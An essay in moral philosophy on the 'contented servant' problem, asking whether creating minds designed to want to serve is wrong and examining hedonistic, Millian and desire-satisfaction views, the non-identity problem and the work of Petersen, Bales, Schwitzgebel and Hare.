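# Which value systems object to contented servitude, and what that means for compromise

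## The contented servant, and three questions to ask about the case

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist, how many of them there will be, and what their lives will be like. Most of its examples concern parents and children, or present and future generations, but a few concern minds made deliberately to serve. A contented servant is a hypothetical mind whose maker chose its desires before it existed, giving it a wish to serve others and a readiness to be happy doing so. Nobody forces it to work, and it has no conflicting desires. Some people hold the happy servant objection, the claim that making a contented servant is wrong, or at least bad, even though the servant is happy and willing.

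Most writing on the case comes from the ethics of artificial intelligence, since designers might one day choose the desires of machines that matter morally. On the Effective Altruism Forum, rgb discusses a passage by Lucius Caviola on what Caviola calls the "happy servants" problem. According to the passage, some versions of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, would permit keeping such minds captive, while several non-utilitarian views condemn making them at all. This split is real, but "non-utilitarian" covers views with little in common, and two people who both dislike the contented servant may have reasons that lead them to ask for quite different things. Those reasons will matter more than their verdicts if they ever have to agree on rules for created minds.

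### Petersen's laundry robot

*The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen 2007) gives the defence of contented servants that later writers answer. Petersen imagines a robot with roughly human intelligence whose makers have wired it to find the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. It turns up at your door hoping to do some washing. Petersen thinks you may let it in, and that its makers did nothing wrong. He calls this engineered robot servitude, which means building and employing non-human persons designed to want to do tasks that humans find unpleasant or inconvenient. He counts the robot as a person in the sense of a being with full moral standing, whatever it is made of.

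Petersen narrows the claim in three ways. He sets aside robots that look over many possible lives and choose to help humans, which he calls a "Robot Volunteer Corps", because they pose no puzzle. He thinks it is wrong to enslave any creature, but that slavery requires forced work against the slave's will, which the laundry robot never does. Finally, he defends only designing robots from scratch, and thinks it plainly wrong to rewrite the desires of somebody who already exists and would have objected.

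Petersen's positive case starts with dogs. Breeders shaped retrievers to love fetching, and nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick, even when the fetching is useful. If anything, it would be unkind to stop the dog. Petersen sees no obvious reason why fetching would be wrong for a far more intelligent dog that loved it just as much. We would find such a life dull, he argues, but only because evolution gave us other tastes. His argument relies on a claim from the philosophy of mind, that intelligence is something like adaptability in the pursuit of goals. On that account, intelligence doesn't determine what the goals are, so a very intelligent creature could want things that baffle us, as our taste for tea might baffle a machine.

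John Danaher set out the argument in steps in a 2013 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Other things equal, it is not wrong for a person to have their deepest desires satisfied. Someone could create an artificial person whose deepest desire is to serve us and make sure they get the chance. Therefore, other things equal, it is not wrong to create such a person.

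The last step is open to challenge because the opening premise, which few would dispute, concerns someone who already has a desire, whereas the conclusion concerns creating someone with that desire. A critic can agree that we should let the laundry robot do the laundry, and even that it would be cruel to stop it, and still object to building it. Petersen himself accepts generous duties towards the robot once it exists. He holds that nobody may own it, and that if it ever reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, making it carry on would be slavery. In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he adds that if nudity became the fashion and the washing ran out, we ought to give the robot some unnecessarily dirty clothes.

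The human parallel comes from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where the state breeds and conditions a caste called the Deltas to embrace menial labour. Petersen treats this parallel as the one persistent objection to his view. If we may engineer eager robot servants, then surely we may engineer eager human ones, and most of us find that repulsive. But we could be repulsed by other features of the Deltas' treatment. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) opens with the scene in which nurses show Delta babies flowers and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature. The shocks hurt, the conditioning is done to children who already exist, and the whole caste lives under others who rule it. Bales, who opposes making willing servants, concedes that the novel does not isolate a single moral consideration.

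### What Bales stipulates away

Bales defines an AI servant as an AI that is made to satisfy our desires or follow our orders, and that does so. Its servitude is willing if it wants to serve and has no contrary desires. He then adds six features to the case, each of which removes a point of dispute.

The servants are roughly as cognitively sophisticated as humans, so the defender cannot argue that they are too simple for their agency to matter much. This also weakens the appeal to retrievers, since respecting a dog's agency may require something different from respecting a person's.

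They are also "mere" servants, without any desires unrelated to their service. A critic therefore can't object that service crowds out something else they want, but a defender can't picture them as butlers with rich lives on their days off either. Bales allows that a being with a broader range of desires, many of which it could shed or had developed for itself, might keep its autonomy while serving humans to some extent. His six features therefore describe an extreme kind of contented servant. A mind that loved both serving and music would still be a contented servant, but some objections to Bales's version would not apply to it.

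The third feature is joy. Serving makes the servants happy, which rules out objections based on drudgery, exhaustion or misery. Bales also stipulates that the servants act morally, so their work never includes anything impermissible. This excludes servants whose masters use them to harm people. Petersen similarly condemns a project to build creatures that want to kill.

Bales's servants are uncoerced and could leave at any time, but they never want to. Older criticism of robot servants relied on ownership and force, and this case requires neither. The case is also a problem for anyone who hopes to protect created minds by guaranteeing them a right to leave, because that right changes nothing for servants who never want to use it.

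The remaining feature is that the servants want to serve from the moment they exist. Nobody has overwritten the desires of an earlier self, so the case doesn't involve brainwashing. Petersen also excludes brainwashing by requiring that servants be designed from scratch. It is less clear whether real machines would ever fit this description. Bales notes that machine learning might change the desires of a system that already has some, which would be closer to brainwashing than to creation, but he sets the matter aside.

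The two philosophers' examples still differ in what the robot wants. Petersen's robot wants clean laundry. From its point of view, it is a coincidence that its work suits us, though its maker intended it. Bales's central case is a robot that wants to serve, and it vacuums because some human would like a clean room. Bales believes much of his argument covers both cases, but an objection to desires to do another person's will applies more strongly to his robot than to Petersen's.

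### Three questions, and a test

People who grant every stipulation of the case and still say something is wrong may mean any of three things, and it helps to name each one.

The welfare question is whether the life is bad for the servant. A life may lack an important good, or even contain something bad, and still be well worth living. So even if the servant misses out on something, it does not follow that it would be better off never having lived.

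The value question is whether the world is worse for containing the servant. Its answer can differ from the answer to the welfare question. Cases in population ethics seem to show that one world can be morally worse than another even though nobody exists for whom it is worse (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*).

The conduct question is whether the maker acts wrongly. In Bales's example, a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should have picked something healthier. Even if she ends up no worse off on balance, he may have acted wrongly, and many would say so without first asking whether he made the world worse.

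How widely an objection applies depends on which question the objector has in mind. Someone who thinks each contented servant makes the world worse has a reason to care about every one of them, no matter who builds it or where, but someone who objects only to the maker's conduct may be satisfied by refusing to build any themselves.

A second distinction, independent of these, is between direct and derived objections. A direct objection still stands when we stipulate that the servant's happiness and willingness are real, lasting and free of side effects. A derived objection rests on the likely consequences of servitude, so it no longer applies if we stipulate that those consequences won't occur. We can tell which kind an objection is by granting the stipulations and checking whether the objector still has a reason to object.

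Petersen discusses David Levy's version of the worry that servants will make us callous, which is that people who treat robots in suspect ways will learn to treat humans the same way. Petersen replies that we easily remember that some people like haggis and others do not, and that a cautious introduction with extensive public education would deal with the remaining risk. One may doubt his optimism, but the objection is derived either way, since it would not apply in a world where nobody's character suffered. The fear that makers will mistake their servants' programmed cheerfulness for joy is also derived. Bales's objection about autonomy is direct, because he grants from the outset that the servants feel joy and still objects.

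Derived objections can still be strong, and they may turn out to matter most in practice, because nobody will ever be certain that a real servant meets the stipulations. Petersen himself warns that people able to build such robots would have a great incentive to find reasons for using them, and he recommends a wide margin for error. Better evidence about the servants' inner lives, or better institutions around them, can answer a derived objection, but more proof that the servant is happy can't answer a direct one, because the objector never denied it.

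### Who has a complaint?

The happy servant objection faces a problem about existence. Petersen's 2011 chapter raises it with an imagined machine, the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification. One button makes a person who loves doing laundry. It is hard to say whom you wrong by pushing it. You cannot have harmed the laundry person by giving it humble desires, since it did not exist before it had them. If you had pushed the button for a sculptor instead, you would have made a different person.

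Petersen rejects the idea that the same robot could have been a sculptor if its makers had loaded different software into the same body. If the person were simply the body, he argues, taking apart an unprogrammed body would harm a person, which he regards as absurd.

This is a version of the non-identity problem. Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, begins from the fact that the slightest difference in the conditions of conception can produce a different person. Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz had each drawn from this fact an argument that we have no obligation to promote the well-being of people beyond the next few generations. Our policies change who gets born, so the people who inherit a damaged world would not have existed without the policies that damaged it.

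Kavka's best-known example is smaller in scale. As retold in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), a blog essay, a couple who want a $50,000 yacht pay for it by agreeing to produce a slave child for an evil man. They know that the contract is irrevocable. The master turns out to be reasonably enlightened, and the boy grows up with a life he would call worth living. He would not have existed without the contract, and he does not wish that he had never been born.

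Most people think the couple did something terrible, but that judgement conflicts with two others that look just as solid. The first, which Bales calls the person-affecting principle, is that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off, on balance, than they would otherwise have been. The second is that giving someone a flawed life worth having does not leave them worse off if their only alternative was no life at all. Anyone who accepts both must conclude that the couple did nothing wrong. Roberts (2024), revising the Stanford entry, still counts the problem among the most challenging in population ethics.

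The contented servant fits the pattern closely. Bales gives two reasons why creating the servant might not leave it worse off. Perhaps nobody can compare existing with not existing from the point of view of the one who exists, or perhaps we can, and a joyful life is no worse than none. He accepts that one of these may well be right and instead attacks the person-affecting principle, using the restaurant case and similar ones in which an act wrongs people without leaving them worse off. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) go further and argue that non-identity is a problem only for teleology, the theories that ground our reasons for action in the value of outcomes. Parfit had suggested that people in the slave child's position would consent to what their makers did, and so would waive any complaint. Hurley and Weinberg answer that when people endorse their existence afterwards, this settles only whether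 they are better off existing. A deontologist, who thinks in terms of what people owe each other, can still say that their makers wronged them.

I think Kavka's case proves less about contented servants than it first seems to, because the slave child is not one. He is somebody's property, and he would presumably do other things if he could. Schwitzgebel (2025) gives a case with the same limit in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. Parents have a child, planning to give it nine happy years and then painlessly kill it to free up money for other things. The killing wrongs a nine-year-old who exists and has a future to lose. Both cases show that creating someone can be wrong even if their life is worth living. Neither identifies what a contented servant could itself complain about, when nobody thwarts it or cuts its life short. Bales says that the complaint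 is impaired autonomy, for both the slave child and the servant, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Replacing a mind and adding one

The Person-o-Matic also shows an ambiguity in the claim that the servant's life could have been better. Suppose you may push only one button, and you choose the laundry person over the sculptor. If the sculptor's life would have been richer, you have created a worse life in place of a better one. Petersen accepts that this may be wrong even though it harms nobody in particular, because an act can be wrong simply for producing less well-being than the alternative. Now suppose you may push both buttons. The sculptor exists either way, and the laundry person's life is an extra, worthwhile one. Petersen sees no good reason to forbid creating the laundry person in this case.

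He supports this by listing what would follow if it were wrong to add lives that are worthwhile but less than ideal. We would have to try to prevent animal births, since animals are capable of only the lowest pleasures. Only parents likely to produce the very best lives would be allowed to have children. And if the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than ours, humans would have to stop reproducing.

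Petersen admits that allowing the addition of a life of simple contentment also has a drawback. Allowing it is the most controversial step in the argument for what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit found that hard to accept but never found a way to avoid it that satisfied him, and Petersen says the problem stumps him too.

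The objection that makers of contented servants could have created better lives instead depends on whether the servants replace other minds or add to them. Petersen treats robots as additions, since designers deciding whether to make a robot are not choosing between it and another particular candidate. Bales points out in a note that anyone able to build AI servants could plausibly build AI non-servants too. Much then depends on scarcity. If energy and materials are limited and makers will use them all on minds of some kind, every servant takes the place of another mind, and the objection has real force. It is much weaker where resources would otherwise go unused. We cannot assess the objection until we know what the makers would have done instead.

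### Two claims about who objects

Schwitzgebel and Petersen give nearly opposite accounts of where the happy servant objection belongs. Schwitzgebel expects a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, to approve of a world full of delighted AI slaves. He says that he and such people, along with consequentialists close to them, will probably just have to disagree. But he claims that the most prominent other views, among which he names Kantian ethics, the major monotheistic religions and the Aristotelian and perfectionist traditions, are already committed to the value of recognising one's own moral worth, which he thinks a contented servant fails to do. On this account the objection is at home almost everywhere except in classical utilitarianism. (The paper is unpublished; Schwitzgebel still listed it as a draft in April 2026.)

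In a 2007 paper, Petersen considers Kant, Aristotle, Mill and population ethics and concludes that hardly any view can explain the objection. He requires an explanation to show why engineering eager human servants is wrong and also to apply to robots. An Aristotelian might say, for instance, that humans have a natural way of flourishing and that engineering them away from it is bad for them. Petersen thinks this would explain the wrong done to the Deltas but would not apply to the laundry robot, because a robot has no nature apart from the one its makers give it. He wrote that he knew of no other explanations, but Bales and several others have since proposed new ones.

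The two claims conflict less directly than they seem to. A view can prize self-respect, as Schwitzgebel says most do, without explaining why it is wrong for a maker to create a happy being that lacks it. His list also omits views that judge a life by whether its desires are satisfied and views that give priority to preventing suffering.

This disagreement rests on another about method. Schwitzgebel tells readers to keep their revulsion at a race of self-abnegating slaves, and to change their moral theory if it doesn't support that reaction. Petersen admits to some of the same unease but gives it little weight, because gut reactions to beings unlike ourselves have such a poor record. If a moral theory provides no objection to the contented servant, someone who follows Schwitzgebel would count that against the theory, while Petersen would take it as some evidence that there is nothing to object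 to.

Petersen and Schwitzgebel broadly agree about hedonism. Petersen is a utilitarian, and Schwitzgebel does not expect to persuade utilitarians, so both would predict that hedonists object least to the contented servant.

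## What hedonistic utilitarianism can object to

That prediction is easy to test, because hedonistic utilitarians judge actions by a sum. According to hedonism, how well a life goes depends only on how much pleasure and pain it contains, where pleasure means any enjoyable experience. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible and count everyone's equally. So for hedonistic utilitarians, the right action is the one that leads to the highest total of pleasure minus pain across everyone who would ever live. Schwitzgebel calls this view classical utilitarianism.

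Suppose a maker can create one contented servant. To use invented figures, the servant would have 8 units of happiness over its life, and the people it serves would gain 2 units between them. The total would be 10 units higher than if the maker left the world as it is, so under hedonistic utilitarianism the maker should create the servant unless another option would raise the total further. A hedonist can recognize that the maker chose the servant's desires and that the servant takes orders and never gives them, but these facts affect the total only if they cause pleasure or pain.

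Under hedonistic utilitarianism, it also doesn't matter who gets the happiness, because only the total counts. *Utilitarianism and Justice*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, gives this as the reason slavery troubles utilitarians. If a servant gets 2 units of happiness and its masters get 8, the outcome is exactly as good as if the servant got 8 and its masters got 2.

Schwitzgebel thinks recognising your own moral worth is good in itself, but he grants that hedonistic utilitarians would value it only insofar as it promoted pleasure or reduced suffering, and he isn't hopeful about adapting his arguments to their view. He also concedes that a world of delighted AI slaves is probably good by utilitarian standards. That leaves open whether the same means could produce a better world, in which case a utilitarian who must choose the best option can reject the world of delighted slaves.

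Two of Schwitzgebel's fictional examples show which cases a hedonist can object to. Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, devotes herself to a disabled girl and ends up in a junkyard, serenely remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel calls her creation an atrocity, while a hedonist would wish only that she had had more happy years. In Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a talking cow recommends its own meat to the diners and goes off to shoot itself. A hedonist can object to this, since the cow presumably had years of pleasure ahead of it and the diners' enjoyment of the meal doesn't make up for losing them. But if the restaurant breeds another equally cheerful cow to replace it, and would not otherwise have done so, the objection mostly goes away.

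Some hedonists maximise average happiness instead of the total. If ten people have 6 units each, adding our servant raises the average from 6 to about 6.4. These hedonists would object to making a servant with only 3 units of its own, who also brought 2 to the others, because it would lower the average to about 5.9. But the objection is to its being less happy than its neighbours, and it would apply equally to a free person with 3 units. The averaging rule also has the unwelcome consequence that, in a world where everyone is in agony, adding someone in slightly less agony counts as an improvement.

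Another alternative is to count only the people who will exist whatever we do. The servant's 8 units then drop out, but the 2 units for the people it serves remain, so making it is still an improvement. Petersen finds that under a restriction of this kind, creating engineered servants could be wrong only if it made someone else worse off, such as parents who had hoped for a different child. Robots have no such parents, and neither do humans grown in vats, as in Huxley's novel.

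### Making a happier mind instead

A hedonistic utilitarian might still object that the servant is a poor use of resources, but only if those resources could produce more pleasure another way. Suppose a fixed amount of energy and material can support either the servant or a free mind that chooses its own aims. If the servant produces 10 units of pleasure in total and the free mind produces 9, including their effects on others, the hedonist picks the servant.

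If designers learn to make free minds happier, so that the same resources yield 11, the hedonist switches to the free mind. If they then raise the servant's own happiness from 8 to 10, the servant is worth 12 and the hedonist switches back.

| Situation | Servant's own happiness | Gain to those served | Servant, total | Free mind, total | Hedonist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 10 | 9 | Servant |
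| Free minds improve | 8 | 2 | 10 | 11 | Free mind |
| Servants improve too | 10 | 2 | 12 | 11 | Servant |

The hedonist compares the servant's happiness plus the gain to those it serves with the free mind's total, and prefers whichever is larger. This preference switches twice, but neither switch reflects a view about servitude itself. Before agreeing to replace servants with free minds, a hedonist would want compensation for the difference between the two totals, which is 1 unit at both the start and the end.

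When the hedonist prefers the free mind to the servant, the reason is its greater pleasure, not its freedom. Suppose there is a third option, a mind that has no projects, serves nobody, and enjoys itself to the value of 15 units. The hedonist prefers it to both the servant and the free mind. Someone who objects to contented servants because they lack independence would probably find this mind no better than the servant, and might find it worse.

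The objection holds only if free minds would produce more happiness than servants, which depends on what designers turn out to be able to do. People generally dislike taking orders and enjoy running their own lives. That is good evidence about humans, but a designer could leave out the dislike of orders. Servants also have an advantage because they take pleasure in work that pleases somebody else as well. A free mind might do as much for others, but nobody has designed it to.

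### Hare and the facts about slavery

Utilitarians had to explain what was wrong with slavery long before anyone proposed robots that are happy to serve. The best-known attempt is the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare's 1979 paper *What Is Wrong with Slavery*. Hare was answering the objection that utilitarians would have to approve of slavery if it ever produced the most happiness. He imagined an island called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good and avoids cruel punishments. On the neighbouring island of Camaica, people are free but poor, and some of them regularly ask to become slaves in Juba.

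Hare admitted that it might be right not to abolish slavery in Juba, but he thought such a place was very unlikely to exist. Given human nature, he thought, masters would probably not treat their slaves humanely for long, and owning slaves would gradually corrupt them morally. The misery would then cancel out the benefits. On this account slavery is wrong because of its results, which a utilitarian has to establish by studying history. The doctoral student natcphd (2013), quoting Hare's paper online in *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, picked out his remark that utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts".

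Hare also explained why slavery seems wrong even in Juba. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking, an idea he first published in 1963 and fully developed in *Moral Thinking* (1981), according to the online profile *Richard Hare*. In everyday life we rely on settled attitudes because we can't calculate the consequences of everything we do. When we have time to reflect, we can ask which attitudes would be best for us to have in the world as it is. Hare thought a deep abhorrence of slavery is one of them. We still feel it when someone describes Juba, though a utilitarian must regard the judgement it prompts as strictly false.

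The University of Maryland notes object that if a theory implies slavery would be right in certain circumstances, and we are sure it would not be, the theory is mistaken even if those circumstances never arise. Hare can answer that we shouldn't be so sure, since our reactions formed in a world where slavery was real and brutal. A further problem is that contented servants may become real. Hare could treat Juba as a fantasy because he took human nature as given, but someone who designs a servant decides its nature. In a 2014 reply to natcphd, Mark Gubrud asked what would follow if drugs, surgery or genetic engineering could make slaves happy. By Hare's own method, we would have to ask whether our old attitude was still the best one to have, given the new facts.

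Some facts about historical slavery clearly don't carry over to contented servitude. Another participant in the thread, posting as Hedonic Treader, argued that the point of enslaving people is to force them into deals they would otherwise refuse. Much of the cruelty of slavery followed from this, because owners had to break resistance and prevent escape, which nobody needs to do to a contented servant. *Three Philosophers on Slavery*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that slavery was incompatible with any great efficiency of labour and that hopeless slavery "effectually brutifies the intellect". Neither objection applies to a servant that loves its work and keeps a humanlike mind.

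natcphd attributes another argument to Hare, that slavery gives unequal weight to the equal interests of slaves and free people. This fits historical slaveholders well, because they counted their slaves' misery for little or nothing. But someone who makes contented servants can weigh their happiness exactly as heavily as anyone else's. In the example above, the servant's 8 units are most of the reason for creating it.

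Hare's worry about the masters is harder to dismiss. Happy servants might make their owners impatient with people who say no, and those people would suffer. Petersen's reply is partly about appearances. Engineered human servants would look like everyone else, so their owners might come to expect servility from ordinary humans, but a laundry robot whose main body is a large bin would encourage no such expectation. This example favors Petersen's reply, though, because a servant that talked as humans do would be easier to confuse with a human, whatever its body looked like. How much harm this would do, and whether teaching people the difference would prevent it, are empirical questions.

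The social effects of servitude are more worrying, since they don't depend on anyone becoming cruel. In an 1862 passage quoted by natcphd, Mill argued that slaveholders valued slavery less for what slaves produced than for the prestige and political power it gave their owners. Contented servants could concentrate power even more effectively. In a podcast interview reproduced by rgb, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines an AI with full legal rights that is programmed to send all its earnings to the company that created it and to vote as the company would like. He notes that giving such minds rights would let their creators reshape society however they wished. A hedonist could have good reason to oppose this, since a few unaccountable owners can make many people miserable.

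All of these objections are derived, so a hedonist has no reason to raise them if owners stay kind and power stays widely spread. But a hedonist need not write those exceptions into law. The University of Maryland notes describe a familiar argument against rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules do the most good. If a rule does good in most cases, adding an exception for the cases where it doesn't would seem to do even more good. Applied here, "never make servants" would become "never make servants unless they are happy and nobody abuses them". The notes also give the reply that people may not be able to keep to the refined rule. Anyone who profits from servants will be tempted to conclude that theirs are the harmless kind. A hedonist who takes this seriously could support a complete ban, while admitting that it forbids some servants whose existence would be an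 improvement.

Hare and the philosopher Gary Varner made a similar case for raising animals humanely for food. They thought two-level utilitarians could treat the animals with respect while regarding them as replaceable. Delon, in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, argues that the case fails on its own terms and that two-level utilitarianism supports alternatives to animal farming. If he is right, utilitarians who defend well-treated servants should ask whether there is a better way to get the work done.

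### Whether the servant is really happy

So far we have assumed that the servant is happy. Without that assumption, hedonists have their strongest practical objection, because a servant that suffers while appearing cheerful lowers total welfare.

Shulman describes how a mind could suffer while agreeing to everything. Designers might create an AI that willingly seeks out painful experiences. Some of its short-term processes would strongly oppose what it is going through, while the processes that steer the whole mind would keep it committed. If asked whether it wanted to continue, it would say yes. A hedonist cares about the pain, which the mind's consent doesn't reduce.

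A little more arithmetic shows how much doubt a hedonist can tolerate. Let q be the probability that the servant is secretly miserable, and suppose that a miserable life scores −8 where a happy one scores 8. Those it serves gain 2 either way. The expected total is then

8(1 − q) − 8q + 2 = 10 − 16q.

If the alternative is a free mind known to be worth 9, the hedonist stops preferring the servant once q passes 1/16, or about 6 per cent. If the alternative is no mind at all, the servant remains worth making until q passes 5/8. So a hedonist needs only modest doubts to object to servants that replace free minds, but grave doubts to object to servants that would be extra minds. Hidden misery might also be much worse than −8. At −100, the limits would fall to just under 1 per cent and just over 9 per cent.

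Schwitzgebel suggests avoiding the problem by building servants without whatever gives a being humanlike moral standing, which might mean without consciousness. If an unconscious machine can do the work equally well, it is worth only the 2 units that it brings to the people it serves. A hedonist who is confident that a conscious servant would be happy will prefer the conscious one, because its own pleasure adds 8 units. On the figures above, this preference reverses when q passes one half. Schwitzgebel's precaution therefore has a drawback for hedonists that it doesn't have for him.

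A hedonist would value evidence about what servants feel, and some of it could come from letting them speak and choose. In the thread natcphd started, the user DanielLC gave an economic reason for employing people instead of enslaving them. If a job is so unpleasant that the misery outweighs the benefit, nobody can hire workers to do it without paying more than it is worth, but an owner can force a slave to do it. Workers who can refuse therefore reveal which jobs are worth doing.

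A worker's power to refuse is evidence of its happiness only if its choices depend on how the work feels. Shulman's willing sufferer would accept every job and never resign, so its loyalty wouldn't show that it was happy. Honest self-reports might be better evidence, unless the designers also trained the mind to describe its pain as joy. In that case, a hedonist would need to examine the mind directly. Either way, the hedonist has reason to want agency requirements only while the servant's feelings are uncertain. Once inspectors could establish that a servant felt what it seemed to feel, its power to refuse would be worth requiring only if it prevented other harms, and a welfare floor would protect most of what the hedonist cares about.

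The happiness might also fail to last, since a robot might reason its way out of wanting to do its job. Petersen expects this to be at least as hard as it is for us to give up eating or sex, which Gandhi and celibate priests show to be possible. Suppose it happened, and the owners could restore the robot's love of laundry without anyone ever finding out, making it happier than it would be anywhere else. The hedonist's rule favours restoring it, because for a hedonist the servant's happiness made its work acceptable, not its willingness. Petersen rules out rewriting an existing person's desires, but he can't get that conclusion from adding up pleasure and pain unless he can point to bad effects.

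### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill's version of utilitarianism seems better suited to object to contented servitude. He held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the pleasures of the intellect and imagination are worth more than those of the body. He proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. He thought they would choose the life that uses their higher faculties even if it brought more discontent, and he concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

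Petersen thinks this is the real source of most people's discomfort. The laundry robot seems to be a fool satisfied, living cheerfully without art, friendship or philosophy. He also thinks that Kantians who complain of its limited autonomy, and Aristotelians who complain that it can't pursue higher ends, are making much the same point.

If we halve the value of the laundry robot's pleasure, it falls from 8 units to 4, and the robot's total falls from 10 to 6. A free mind whose 9 units came from higher pleasures would then be the better choice. But this result depends on the robot's work being laundry. Petersen points out that we could also design robots that want to paint great works of art or solve hard mathematical problems for us. He borrows another example, a robot nanny, from Mark Walker, a philosopher who opposes robot servants. The nanny's life might be thoroughly fulfilling, as the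 lives of many human nannies are. These servants keep their full 8 units, and the hedonist again prefers them to the free mind. A free person who cared only for laundry would lose as much as the robot does, so Mill's distinction counts against dull lives rather than against servitude.

Mill's test may not be able to show that the laundry robot's pleasures are low. Mill relied on judges who had experienced both kinds of pleasure. A robot with humanlike intelligence could read poetry, understand it, and still prefer the laundry, because its makers designed it to. Human judges would disagree, but evolution gave them their tastes. If Mill's followers dismiss the robot's preference because it was designed, they need to explain why evolved preferences are more reliable. An old objection also holds that distinguishing higher from lower pleasures abandons hedonism. If intellectual pleasures are better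 because they are more enjoyable, hedonists have already counted the difference, and if they are better for some other reason, something besides pleasure matters.

If Mill is right that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, we have a reason to choose Socrates over the fool when we can have only one of them. Petersen notes that this reason is very demanding. If it is wrong to create a lower life instead of a higher one, parents would have to give their children radical genetic enhancements for still higher pleasures as soon as these became available. The reason doesn't apply when the servant is created in addition to higher lives, and Petersen sees nothing wrong with creating a servant in that case.

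A short argument leads from such additions to Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Suppose a world contains ten people with 10 units of happiness each, and we add ten laundry workers with 4 units each without affecting anyone else. If adding worthwhile lives doesn't make things worse, this world of twenty people is no worse than the first. Its total is 140 and its average is 7. A world in which all twenty have 8 units has a higher total, a higher average and complete equality, so it seems better. Twenty people at 8 are therefore no worse than ten people at 10. Taking these steps ten times in all, in the same proportions, gives 10,240 people with just over 1 unit each, which is supposedly no worse than the ten very happy people at the start.

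A hedonist who maximises total happiness doesn't need these steps, because 10,240 lives at just over 1 unit come to about 11,000 units, against 100 for the original ten people. Hedonists who find this unacceptable have to reject something, perhaps the idea that adding worthwhile lives never makes things worse. They could say that a life improves the world only if it reaches some minimum level of happiness. They could then object to adding some servants, even where resources would otherwise go unused.

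But this objection applies only to servants whose lives are barely worth living. Measured by pleasure alone, the life of Petersen's laundry robot could be far above any plausible minimum, and might be better than ours. A hedonist could put its life below the minimum by discounting its pleasures, as Mill would, but the robot mathematician's life would still be above it.

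## What desire-satisfaction views can object to

Hedonists approve of the contented servant because it enjoys its life. People who hold a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being can approve of it without appealing to enjoyment. On the simplest version, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, and badly to the extent that they don't. As Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the standard forms give more weight to stronger desires, and they count a desire as fulfilled if it comes true, whether or not the person knows it or feels satisfied.

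The contented servant does extremely well on this version. It wants to serve, spends its life serving, and has no unsatisfied desires. Its maker could improve its life further just by making its desire to serve stronger.

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) argues against adding up desires in this way, using an example in which Parfit injects you with an addictive drug. From then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he always supplies. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we add up your desires by strength, the injection has made your life better, which Parfit finds implausible. He prefers to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would have refused the drug beforehand and would later prefer to be rid of it, so if we count only global preferences,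 you are no better off.

Unlike the addict, the servant has no earlier self that would have refused. If it considers its life as a whole, it is glad to be a servant, so the global version gives the same verdict as the simple one. Parfit adds that we should consider the preferences a person would have had in the other lives open to them. If we could rewire the servant as a sculptor, and it would then be much gladder of sculpting than it now is of serving, sculpting would be the better life for it. But the maker can avoid this result by making the servant want to serve more strongly, and on Petersen's account the sculptor would be a different person, so sculpting would not be a life open to the servant.

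### If the servant knew all the facts

People often want things that turn out badly for them, so many desire theorists count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. These theorists can object to some cases of contented servitude. A servant might be devoted only because it thinks its masters are fond of it, and lose interest on learning that they find it ridiculous. The objection is to the servant's ignorance, so it doesn't apply to a servant that would still want to serve after learning all the relevant facts.

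A critic could object to the servant's life if no fully informed mind would want it, but Heathwood doubts that information must always remove such desires. The usual test case is John Rawls's man who knows his alternatives and still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Heathwood suspects that people who expect information to change such a man's mind are assuming that informing someone also removes desires for things not worth having. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, made that assumption openly. According to Parfit, Sidgwick concluded that what is good for someone is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. A critic who follows Sidgwick can object to the servant's life, but the objection then depends on a view about what is worth wanting, which the desire theory was supposed to do without.

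Objecting to how the servant got its desires runs into the same difficulty. Thomas Schwartz, in a chapter of Miller and Williams's collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982), counts "malconditioned" preferences, which illicit or unfortunate conditioning has warped, among defective preferences. For example, political propaganda might make someone prefer national glory to their own continued existence. The servant had no earlier preferences to warp, so we could call its design illicit only if we already had another reason to think making servants is wrong.

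### Desires about other people's lives

Some desires seem to have nothing to do with how well our own lives go. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. On the simple theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he thinks is absurd. He suggests counting only desires about our own lives, and calls this the Success Theory.

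Mark Overvold reached a similar restriction by thinking about self-sacrifice. In his example, as Heathwood retells it in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011), a father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident so that his life insurance will pay for their education. To sacrifice yourself, you have to act voluntarily, know what you are doing, and do something worse for you than an alternative. Overvold argued that if you act voluntarily and with full knowledge, you are doing what you most want. If well-being consists in getting what you most want, then your act can't be worse for you, and self-sacrifice is impossible.

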